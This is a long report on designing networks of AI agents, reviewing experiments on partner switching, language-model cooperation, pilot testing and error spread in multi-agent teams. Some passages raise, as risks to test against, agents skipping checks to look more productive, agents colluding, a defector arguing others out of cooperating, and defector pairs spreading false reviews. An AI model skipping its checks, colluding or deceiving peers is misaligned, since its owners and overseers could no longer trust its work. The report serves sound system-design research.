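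The evidence for the rule is limited. Rand and colleagues tested it only on rings, with players who could see their neighbours' earnings. *Social influence on complex networks* (2025) modelled how players in behavioural experiments respond to their neighbours, and concluded that network structure either has no effect on cooperation or changes it by about 0.5% for each additional connection per player.

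### Letting players change partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let players cut links and make new ones. Nearly 800 people took part, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reports that groups in that experiment averaged 20 people. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so games averaged five rounds.

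After each round, the researchers picked some pairs of players at random. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could cut their link, or create one if they had none. Cooperation declined when the researchers picked 10% of pairs, as it did when links were fixed or reshuffled, but stayed high when they picked 30%.

Reviewing 10% of pairs per round was too low, perhaps because players rarely had the chance to cut off a particular neighbour. A player can do so only if that pair is selected for review and the player is chosen to decide. The chance of this in any round is half the share of pairs reviewed, or 5% when 10% of pairs are reviewed.

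| Pairs reviewed per round | Chance of being able to cut a given link | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20 rounds |
| 30% | 15% | 6.7 rounds |
| 70% | 35% | 2.9 rounds |
| 100% | 50% | 2 rounds |

At 10%, a cooperator would wait four times the length of an average game for a chance to drop a particular defector. At 30%, that wait was still long, but a defector with six cooperating neighbours could lose almost one of them per round.

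Losing partners also seems to have changed how people played. Defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others shunned them, according to the Harvard Gazette. Jordan and colleagues found that players in the 30% condition were fairly likely to switch to cooperating even when their neighbours were defecting. They suggest that these players hoped to attract better partners.

*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) reported a similar benefit in groups of 24. Players could choose whom to approach as well as whom to drop. Partner switching raised cooperation and average payoffs, and cooperators ended up with more links to one another.

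More partner switching doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested nine switching rates, with 0% to 100% of pairs coming up for review each round. They ran 90 sessions with 1,529 people, who played 15-round games with the same payoffs as in the 2011 experiment. About 65% of players cooperated at the start, whatever the rate. Cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs came up for review, and it visibly declined at 0%, 30% and 100%.

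The games in 2011 were much shorter on average, so cooperation had less time to break down. This may explain why the 2011 result seems to conflict with the decline at 30%. No single rate is likely to suit every platform.

At low rates of partner switching, players accepted almost any link they could get, including links to defectors. At very high rates, cooperators could cut links quickly, but defectors kept creating new ones without their consent, and many cooperators then gave up cooperating. A cooperator became more likely than not to defect once fewer than 41.7% of its neighbours cooperated, while a defector became more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86% did. Some players defected throughout, however many links they lost.

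Wang, Suri and Watts found that cooperation kept rising with the rate of switching, without such a peak. In their experiment, both players had to agree to a new link, so a defector could not link to a cooperator who refused. Shirado and colleagues say that their results would probably have been different under that rule. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. Wang, Suri and Watts let the same 108 people play in several sessions, which gave them time to learn the game. Requiring consent is a sensible precaution, but the comparison doesn't prove that consent makes unlimited switching safe.

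The rate of partner switching can also affect how the gains are shared. *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality* (2015) found that moderate switching made groups richer and less unequal. It reports the same numbers of players and sessions as Shirado and colleagues.

Giving players new neighbours isn't enough to increase cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty spaces, and this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the people at the edges grew tired of being cheated.

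### Why losing a partner deters defection

In most of these experiments, players had to either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. A cooperator who defected in response to one defector would therefore also have hurt every cooperating neighbour. Cutting the link punishes only the defector, and the cooperator loses nothing by doing it.

Whether the threat works depends on what a dropped agent loses. For the checking agents, skipping one check saves c = 1, while a partner that checks in return is worth b − c = 2 per round. Suppose that skipping a check raises the chance of losing the partner by q, and that a dropped agent then goes m rounds without a replacement. Skipping doesn't pay if:

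q × m × (b − c) > c

If q is one in four, the dropped agent has to go more than two rounds without a partner. If it finds a new partner immediately, m is zero and the threat has no effect. A marketplace weakens this punishment if it instantly supplies every agent with new clients or lets a dropped agent return under a new name.

Agents also have to know who defected, or q will be close to zero. *Know Thy Neighbor* found that cooperation in changing networks can suffer when players have to pay for information about others, which is a reason to show agents each other's records for free.

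The records may not need to be extensive. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, varied how much 2,675 players could see of one another's reputations. Reputation influenced whom players chose as partners, but the overall level of cooperation depended on whether they could switch partners. It seems to have been enough for players to see how their own partners behaved.

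Finally, cooperators have to leave defectors before starting to imitate them. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018) studies a model that repeatedly picks a link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, one of the two copies the other's strategy, and the higher earner is usually the one copied. Otherwise, the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random agent.

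Suppose half of a large population defects. A cooperator that leaves a defector then has an even chance of meeting another defector and having to try again. Its chance of reaching a cooperator before any copying happens is (1 − w)/(1 + w), which is 82% if w is 0.1 but only 33% if w is 0.5. An operator whose agents change strategy every few interactions would need to let them switch partners even faster.

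It is uncertain how much AI agents would gain from switching partners, partly because the gains may depend on the players' motives. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) sorted players in advance into egoists and people who care about others' payoffs. They found that concern for others affected how the network developed and raised cooperation. Results from ordinary groups of people may therefore be too optimistic for agents that only maximise their own score.

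In the 2018 experiment, players who could decide separately for each partner whether to cooperate cooperated as much in fixed networks as in networks they could rewire. Much of the advantage of switching in the other experiments may therefore have come from the rule that players had to treat all their neighbours alike. Most AI agents can help one partner and refuse another, so they can use direct reciprocity without switching partners.

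### Letting a planner recommend links

Agents usually know only a small part of the network, while the platform may be able to see all of it. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI planner in simulations to recommend which links to create or break, then tested it on groups of 16 people playing for money. By the end of the game, cooperation averaged 77.7% in the 13 groups with the planner, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups with fixed links.

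The trained planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods where almost everyone cooperated, which encouraged the defectors to cooperate too. The researchers also tested the more obvious strategy of separating defectors from cooperators.

This fits the switching points that Shirado and colleagues measured. A defector with five cooperating neighbours is above the 86% mark, so it is likely to change. If each of those neighbours has four other cooperating partners, 80% of its partners cooperate, well above the level at which people tend to stop cooperating. The danger is that a defector may never change and will exploit its neighbours for as long as the planner leaves it there. An operator could set a time limit on such placements and isolate any agent that still defects when the limit expires.

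A planner can raise cooperation without seeing the whole network. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 groups. They added bots, simple programs with only local information, to some of the groups. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. Bots that only played tit-for-tat were less effective.

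In theory, changing the network can help cooperation even if the changes don't depend on how agents behave. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) analyses a population of two communities joined by a single link. One community is a star and the other a complete network, and they exchange layouts from time to time. With 17 or more agents, neither layout favours cooperation if it stays fixed. But if the communities exchange layouts about as often as each agent updates its strategy, the threshold in a large population is about 7.

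That is too high for the checking agents, and the calculation again assumes weak selection and death-birth updating. Still, the result means an operator can't judge a rotating schedule by calculating each network's threshold separately.

### Adding agents that the platform controls

A platform can also place its own agents among the others. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) call these agents algorithmic nodes in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. Each one follows a fixed strategy. In the basic model, ordinary agents interact with the nodes but copy only one another.

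Fu and colleagues compared two types. Neutral nodes have no effect on their neighbours' payoffs. Tit-for-tat nodes give b − c to a neighbour that cooperates and nothing to one that defects. The nodes occupy a randomly chosen share p of the positions in a large network where everyone has k neighbours. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, their results imply these thresholds:

Neutral nodes: (b/c)* = k − p(k − 1)

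Tit-for-tat nodes: (b/c)* = k / (1 + p(k − 1))

With no nodes, both formulas give the usual threshold of k. The table shows the share of positions at which the threshold falls to 3, so the platform would need to give checking agents slightly more than that share.

| Neighbours per agent | Neutral nodes | Tit-for-tat nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 78% | 26% |

Neutral nodes help by replacing some of each ordinary agent's ordinary neighbours, which has much the same effect as lowering the degree. Tit-for-tat nodes do this too, but they also make cooperation more rewarding than defection, so the platform needs fewer of them.

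Too many nodes reduce cooperation, because they separate cooperators from one another and cut the paths along which cooperation could spread. In simulations of 800 positions with four neighbours each and a b/c of 3.5, cooperation peaked when nodes held 40% to 50% of the positions. A platform would rarely want to run that many agents of its own, so the minimum share is more useful in practice.

Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language-model agents served as the nodes, with policies such as always cooperating or being slow to punish. They again found a minimum and an optimal number. However, the ordinary agents were simple programs that copied successful neighbours, and no people took part, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for planners that recommend links.

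### Choosing an arrangement

The rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to a large platform. Reviewing 30% of pairs gives each member of a group of 20 about three decisions per round. In a population of 1,000, the same rate would give each agent about 150. A more useful measure is how long an agent has to wait before it can leave a bad partner.

At the best rate in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, that wait averaged about three rounds in a 15-round game. An operator could therefore start by letting agents leave within about a fifth of the time partnerships normally last. This is only a first guess, which the operator should adjust after testing how its own agents choose partners.

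In the hypothetical translation market, buyers can judge each seller separately and remember its work. Long relationships should therefore support careful work, and buyers need the freedom to leave mainly in case a seller doesn't improve. The table applies only to relationships the operator wants to foster, so it leaves out those between rival sellers.

| Situation | Arrangement | How often partners should change |
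|---|---|---|
| Each agent has few partners, and b/c is well above their number | Fix the links | Only when an agent fails or leaves |
| Agents meet repeatedly, remember each partner and can treat each one differently | Fix the links, with a way to leave | Rarely |
| Agents must treat all partners alike, and b/c is below the number of partners | Allow switching, and require both agents to accept a new link | Agents can leave within about a fifth of a normal partnership |
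| As above, but agents can create links without consent | Allow switching, and limit how many new links a dropped agent can create | At a moderate rate, since defectors may return faster than others can drop them |
| Agents can't see what their partners did, or can return under new names | Keep the links fixed until records and identities are reliable | Not yet |
| The platform can see behaviour that agents can't, or good partners are hard to find | Recommend links, and try placing defectors among cooperators for a limited time | When a recommendation is likely to improve an agent's behaviour or protect its partners |
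| Cooperation is just below the threshold, and the platform can run agents of its own | Add tit-for-tat agents, after a trial | No change needed |

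## Testing whether the agents respond to the network

Few deployed agents change strategy by copying successful neighbours, although the threshold calculations assume they do. Some learn only from their own rewards and never see their neighbours' rewards, while language-model agents usually decide from a prompt and a record of past events. An operator therefore needs to run a small pilot with its own agents on the planned network.

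Copying is a reasonable assumption if the agents' owners do the copying. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. They then simulated populations in which higher-earning players were more likely to be cloned, much as owners might reuse the best-performing agent's prompt.

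Even there, the results depended on the model. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative strategies, which averaged 1.55. Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies earned almost the same against each other, at 1.42 and 1.41.

Agents that learn for themselves may also behave like copiers. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) presents evidence that games with learned behaviour can be qualitatively equivalent to games with fixed update rules. But an operator can't know in advance whether its own agents will behave this way.

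### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, put 32 agents on a network and trained each by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that have brought higher rewards. Each agent repeatedly met a random neighbour, saw that neighbour's last action and chose whether to cooperate. The ratio b/c was 5.

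The researchers generated 100 random networks, 100 networks with hubs, and 100 small-world networks, and ran each for 100,000 rounds. A small-world network starts with four neighbours per agent in a regular pattern, and some of its links are then rewired at random. The table shows how often both agents defected in the last 100 rounds. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

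| Network | Longer paths | Shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Few such networks | Above 80% when path length was below 2.5, with one exception |
| With hubs | No more than 60% when it was above 3 | Above 80% in many networks when it was below 2.5 |
| Small-world | Below 60% when it was above 3.5 | Up to more than 90% when it was below 3 |

In the random and hub networks, shorter paths came with more neighbours, so either could have caused the defection. The small-world networks are more informative because their agents always had four neighbours on average. However, rewiring also breaks up groups of agents that are all linked to one another, so path length may not be the only cause.

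The degree rule would not have revealed this difference. For 32 copying agents with four neighbours each, the threshold is 5 however the links are arranged. Rewiring makes the degrees slightly unequal, so the comparison isn't exact, but an operator using only the average degree would have treated all 100 small-world networks alike.

Son and colleagues explain the effect of having many neighbours through the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to its next payoff relative to the current one. Suppose an agent always faces a tit-for-tat opponent. The agent's payoff is 0.2 for mutual cooperation, 0.3 for exploiting the opponent, −0.3 for being exploited and −0.2 for mutual defection.

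| Behaviour | Total value with a discount factor of 0.99 | With a discount factor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 0.25 |
| Alternate | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Always defect | −19.5 | 0.25 |

The break-even point of 0.2 is c/b, which is also the minimum chance of another meeting that direct reciprocity requires. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy several times in a row. According to Son and colleagues, this works much like a lower discount factor, making cooperation less attractive. Short paths weaken cooperation further, because defection spreads from an agent to its neighbours and needs fewer steps to reach everyone.

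### Showing agents whom they are dealing with

In a second experiment, agents of the same kind could each choose any of the other 31 as a partner. The researchers varied how many of an opponent's past actions agents saw (one, five or ten) and whether they also saw the opponent's identity. They ran each of the six versions 20 times, for 200,000 rounds.

Without identities, the final level of mutual cooperation didn't differ significantly with the length of the record. With identities, it fell below 30% when the record held only one past action. When the record held five or ten, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer differed significantly from the versions without identities.

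This happens because knowing opponents' identities lets an agent learn a separate behaviour for each one, which is easier for defectors. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it mostly plays against the victim it chose and has only that opponent to learn about. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. With a longer record of past play, a cooperator can respond to what an opponent has done, whoever that opponent is.

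Persistent names may therefore be harmful if agents see little else about one another. A marketplace that shows only a provider's name and latest rating would be closer to this harmful case than one that shows the provider's last ten jobs.

The experiment also shows that an operator who stops a pilot early could reject an arrangement that would later work. With five or ten past actions and no identities, mutual cooperation rose, fell as defectors exploited cooperators, and then rose again, peaking only after about 100,000 rounds.

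### Language models on fixed and reshuffled networks

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents on the two networks from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment with high-school students. One was a lattice of 625 positions with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 positions with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In the reshuffled versions, every position kept its number of neighbours, but the neighbours changed each round.

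The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the fixed lattice. They chose a Llama 4 model for the remaining tests because its average cooperation rate was closest to that of the students, who had cooperated 29% to 41% of the time across the four conditions.

| Network | Fixed links | Links reshuffled each round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 points |
| Uneven | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 points |

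This comparison is useful because it removes lasting partnerships without changing any agent's degree. The result on the lattice matches the direction the theory predicts, but the result on the uneven network goes the opposite way. An operator therefore can't assume that keeping links fixed will help agents like these.

Lasting links may still matter to language models despite this experiment's result. Most conditions were run only once, so chance could account for differences of five points. Each prompt described only the previous round, which gave an agent little way to tell whether its neighbours had stayed the same. The game was also unusually forgiving, because an agent facing a defector earned zero whether it cooperated or defected. The prompt also said that the neighbours were human, and the researchers report that this substantially affected behaviour.

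Although the averages were similar, agents on the fixed lattice that had just defected also reacted to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. The switching points that Shirado and colleagues measured in people therefore need retesting on language models before an operator uses them.

### When the model matters more than the network

The nine models cooperated at markedly different rates on the same lattice. Changing a model's alignment training also changed its behavior. Other experiments with language models found similar differences, and in several of them the choice of model mattered more than the network.

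In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds. Each had a prompt based on one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The table shows the average cooperation rate. Llama had three runs with different random seeds, which determine choices such as where each personality is placed in the network.

| Network | Llama, run 1 | Llama, run 2 | Llama, run 3 | Gemma | Qwen |
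|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 14.0% | 5.7% |
| Small-world, 50% rewired | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| With hubs | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 18.2% | 6.3% |

Changing the seed moved cooperation on the regular network by up to 16.8 percentage points, while the largest gap between networks within a run was 11.1 points. Replacing Llama with Qwen lowered cooperation by more than either amount and almost eliminated the differences between networks. The models were small, with at most about four billion parameters, so the percentages are of little use for predicting how current models would behave.

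The network measurements don't fit Qiu's argument that the regular network did best because neighbours in it tend to be linked to one another, which protects groups of cooperators. The regular network's clustering, a measure of how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, was 0.09, compared with 0.34 in the small-world network with 10% rewired. Path length doesn't explain the order either, since that small-world network had longer paths than the regular one and still did slightly worse.

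A more informative test removed the part of the prompt that summarised how many of an agent's neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Without it, cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% on all four networks, and the differences between them disappeared. The network affected these agents mainly through the information about it in their prompts. A pilot could therefore give the wrong answer if it shows agents more or less about their neighbours than the real platform will.

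Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, reached a different conclusion about networks. They tested groups of eight agents, running four different models, in which agents could also add and drop links. Cooperation averaged 76% when the group started as a random network and 66% when it started as a small-world one. They attribute the difference to the random structure, but the random network began with an average of 2.5 neighbours per agent and the small-world network with 6.25, out of a possible 7. The advantage may have come from having fewer neighbours, as the theory predicts. Comparing networks of equal degree would have shown whether structure or the number of neighbours was responsible.

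Here too, the model made a larger difference than the network. Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time on every network, while Phi-3 never cooperated more than 37% of the time. The instructions also mattered. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's.

### Agents that cooperate out of habit

A high cooperation rate doesn't prove that agents are responding to the network, or to anything else. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below its target of 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept.

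Four of the five models kept contributing even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Several could correctly say which choice would earn more at a given risk, yet they contributed about the same amount at every risk level. Asking agents what they would do therefore can't replace observing how they play.

Some of this behaviour depended on the prompt. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units on average. When the prompt added that only the model's own payoff mattered, the model contributed 0.3.

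Tests with identical agents also missed a weakness. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target because each agent contributed exactly its share. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the other agents had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall.

### A pilot for the checking agents

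Suppose the operator plans to put 24 checking agents on a ring, where each can check the work of its two neighbours. b/c is 3, which is above the ring's threshold of 2.2, so the network favours checking if the agents copy their neighbours under death-birth updating and weak selection. The pilot tests whether the real agents check more on this ring than they would elsewhere.

| Run | Set-up | Question |
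|---|---|---|
| Planned network | The same ring throughout | How often do agents check? |
| Reshuffled network | A new random ring each round | Do lasting partners matter? |
| Complete network | Every agent has 23 neighbours | Does having few partners matter? |
| No benefit | The planned ring, with work that needs no checking | Do agents check out of habit? |
| Model swap | All three networks with another model, then with a mixture | Does the result depend on the model? |
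| Seeded defector | All three networks, with one agent that never checks | Does one bad agent stop the others? |

During the pilot, the agents should have the same prompts, memory and information about one another as they will on the platform. The operator shouldn't tell them when the pilot will end, since some may stop cooperating in the last round. The operator should compare the share of possible checks that agents carry out, because the complete network gives them far more opportunities to check than the ring. It should also record how each agent's choices vary with its neighbours' previous actions, which shows directly whether the agents respond to them.

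For the model swap, the operator should include the models customers are likely to bring. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that in public goods games, some models became more cooperative over time, some became less cooperative, some did not change, and some fluctuated. A short trial of one model could miss both these changes and the differences between models.

The seeded defector should be able to talk if agents on the platform can. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five discussed each move and then voted. One agent trained to argue for cooperation raised its team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, but to just 38% when it could only announce its vote. A defector that argues well might similarly lower cooperation.

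Agents' responses may also depend on what they hear about the defector. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents that shared reports gradually stopped helping a silent agent that always defected. Most models also did better than a pair of defectors that praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. An operator whose platform has reviews should test the agents against both the silent defector and the pair.

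If the planned network has hubs, the operator should also put the defector at one of them. When Qiu gave the five best-connected of 50 agents a controlling, goal-driven personality, cooperation fell from 43.8% to 28%. A considerate personality in the same positions raised it to 67.5%.

### How large an effect is enough

The operator should decide before the pilot how much improvement would justify using the network. Suppose the ring loses 0.2 units of value per possible check, perhaps because work has to wait until one of two particular agents is free. Each extra check creates b − c = 2 units, so the ring is worth using only if it raises the share of possible checks that agents carry out by more than 10 percentage points over the complete network.

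The average gain has to be clearly above that figure, so the operator needs several seeds. It should use the same seeds on every network and compare the networks within each seed. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents in the same run influence one another.

Qiu's results show why three seeds are too few. The regular network beat the small-world network with 50% rewired by 11.1, 6.5 and 4.3 points across the three seeds, an average of 7.3. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16 points, so we can't rule out that the networks perform equally well.

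If the gain in the operator's own pilot has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the interval extends about 7 points either side of the average with ten seeds and about 5 with twenty. An average gain of 15 points would then justify the ring if the operator ran twenty seeds, but not if it ran only ten.

If the reshuffled ring does as well as the fixed one, the operator should choose the reshuffled ring, because agents whose partners keep changing have fewer chances to collude. If only the fixed ring passes, the operator needs lasting partnerships. If the agents check just as often when checking is useless, the pilot gives no reason to prefer the ring, and the operator can choose a network on other grounds, such as how well it catches errors. If the gain disappears when the model changes, the operator must repeat the pilot whenever owners upgrade their agents.

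## Arranging a team of agents so that errors are caught

When one owner runs a team of agents on a shared task, the main danger is that an honest mistake will spread from one agent to another. For example, one agent misreads a source, another builds on its summary, and the error ends up in the final answer. The links that spread mistakes also let agents notice each other's mistakes. An attacker can send hostile messages over the same links, and stopping that takes further measures.

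### Why a star can suit a team

A star never favours cooperation in the evolutionary model, because an outer agent that pays to help the hub gains nothing over its competitors.

The workers in a team face no such dilemma among themselves. Their owner pays for all the computing and receives all the benefit, so a check that costs 1 unit and saves 3 units of rework leaves the owner 2 units better off, whichever agent does it. The owner can therefore instruct the workers to check. The dilemma returns only if the owner keeps or copies workers based on their individual output, because a worker that skips its checks will look more productive.

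A star also sends every result through one agent, the hub, which can compare the results before combining them. But the hub's own mistakes can reach everyone.

### How many errors survive a check

Suppose n workers each do one part of a task. Each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker catches and corrects a share d of the errors. The chance that at least one error survives is:

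1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses this formula to compare teams with and without a central reviewer. With five workers and p = 0.1, the chance that an error survives is 41% without a reviewer. A reviewer with d = 0.75 cuts the error rate for each part from 10% to 2.5%, which lowers that chance to 12%.

| Workers | No checker | Checker catches 50% | Checker catches 75% | Checker catches 90% |
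|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 40% | 18% |

The risk grows down the table because there are more parts to get wrong. A single agent that did all five parts at the same error rate would also have a 41% chance of making a mistake. The owner can therefore use the formula to judge how much a checker helps, but not to decide whether to split the task. The formula also assumes that the checker never spoils good work.

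### When workers make the same mistakes

Workers that run the same model are unlikely to err independently. In an extreme case, all five misread the instructions together 10% of the time and otherwise make no mistakes. The chance of at least one error is then 10%, instead of the 41% it would be if each worker erred independently 10% of the time, but whenever there is an error, all five parts are wrong. Comparing the workers' answers won't reveal the error, because the answers agree.

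A checker that runs the same model as the agents it checks may miss the same errors they do. If it therefore catches only half as many errors, its detection rate d falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the chance that an error survives rises from 12% to 28%.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they come from the same developer or if both are accurate. An owner should therefore prefer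 a checker from another developer, but upgrading both models may make their mistakes more alike.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates how shared mistakes affect voting. Nine workers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in only 1.96% of cases. But if the workers all rely on the same faulty evidence in one case out of ten, and each one's error rate rises to 80% in those cases, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time overall. Even unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time.

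### How teams compare with a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026, compared five arrangements on six benchmarks. With eight or nine models per benchmark, this made 260 configurations. The arrangements were:

- a single agent
- independent workers, whose outputs an aggregator joined together without comparing them
- a star with an orchestrator
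- a complete network whose agents debated
- a hybrid, which added some links between workers to the star

Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, and teams normally had three workers. The table shows how two of the arrangements changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent workers | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
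| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among workers. One could follow regulatory news, another could read company filings and a third could assess a firm's operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the blocks and crafted it. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

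The paper's figures for "error amplification" measure how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated them by analysing the tokens (pieces of text) in the records of each run. Relative to a single agent, error amplification was 17.2 times for independent workers, 7.8 for the complete network, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the star. This doesn't mean that independent workers gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

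The paper also compares the share of tasks that failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. But single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9. Independent workers failed 63%, a ratio of about 1.2.

The larger figures are a poor guide to choosing a network, because error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other team features, such as efficiency. Their results for factual errors are easier to use. On average, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent workers made 4.6% more. If the checker in the five-worker example caught only 23% of errors, it would lower the chance of a surviving error from 41% to 33%.

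Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement of agents. It explained a modest share of the variation in success across configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination added little.

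The equation was better at ranking arrangements, and identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested three newer models on web browsing, the equation ranked the hybrid first each time, and the hybrid was never the best. An owner can use such an equation to decide which arrangements to test first, but still needs to test them.

### How densely to link the workers

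Whether workers should talk to each other depends on whether they are more likely to pass on mistakes or good ideas. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The experiment started with every agent linked to every other and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

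The first test of each network used 500 questions that the team normally got right. One agent was made to give a wrong answer, and the test measured how often the team's final answer became wrong. The second test used 500 questions that the team normally got wrong, and one agent was given the right answer.

The chain reduced the spread of planted errors by up to 19% compared with the complete network. But the complete network spread planted correct answers 10.5% better. Teams were most accurate with a moderate number of links.

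In further tests with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, random networks averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5% and complete networks 82.2%. Asking a single agent several times and taking its most common answer scored 83.9%, better than the complete network. This cheaper method is worth trying before an owner puts all its workers on a shared channel.

Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. They also trained a program on 40 or 60 sample questions to choose the links for each question, and it averaged 91.4%. An owner who has past jobs with known answers could do something similar.

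A star's small number of links doesn't by itself contain errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through teams with a hub or many links, and more slowly through decentralised ones. A hub that forwards whatever it receives therefore spreads errors quickly without catching any.

### Earlier tests with faulty agents

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, which first appeared in 2024, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one faulty agent in each team. They tested six existing systems on code, mathematics, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These models are far behind current ones, so the effect sizes may no longer hold.

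| Structure | How the agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees agents that also talk to each other | About 5.5% |
| Flat | All the agents talk in both directions | About 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | About 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing faults. However, the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, of 9.2% and 12.1%. There were only two systems of each kind, and their roles and prompts differed, so structure may not explain the whole difference.

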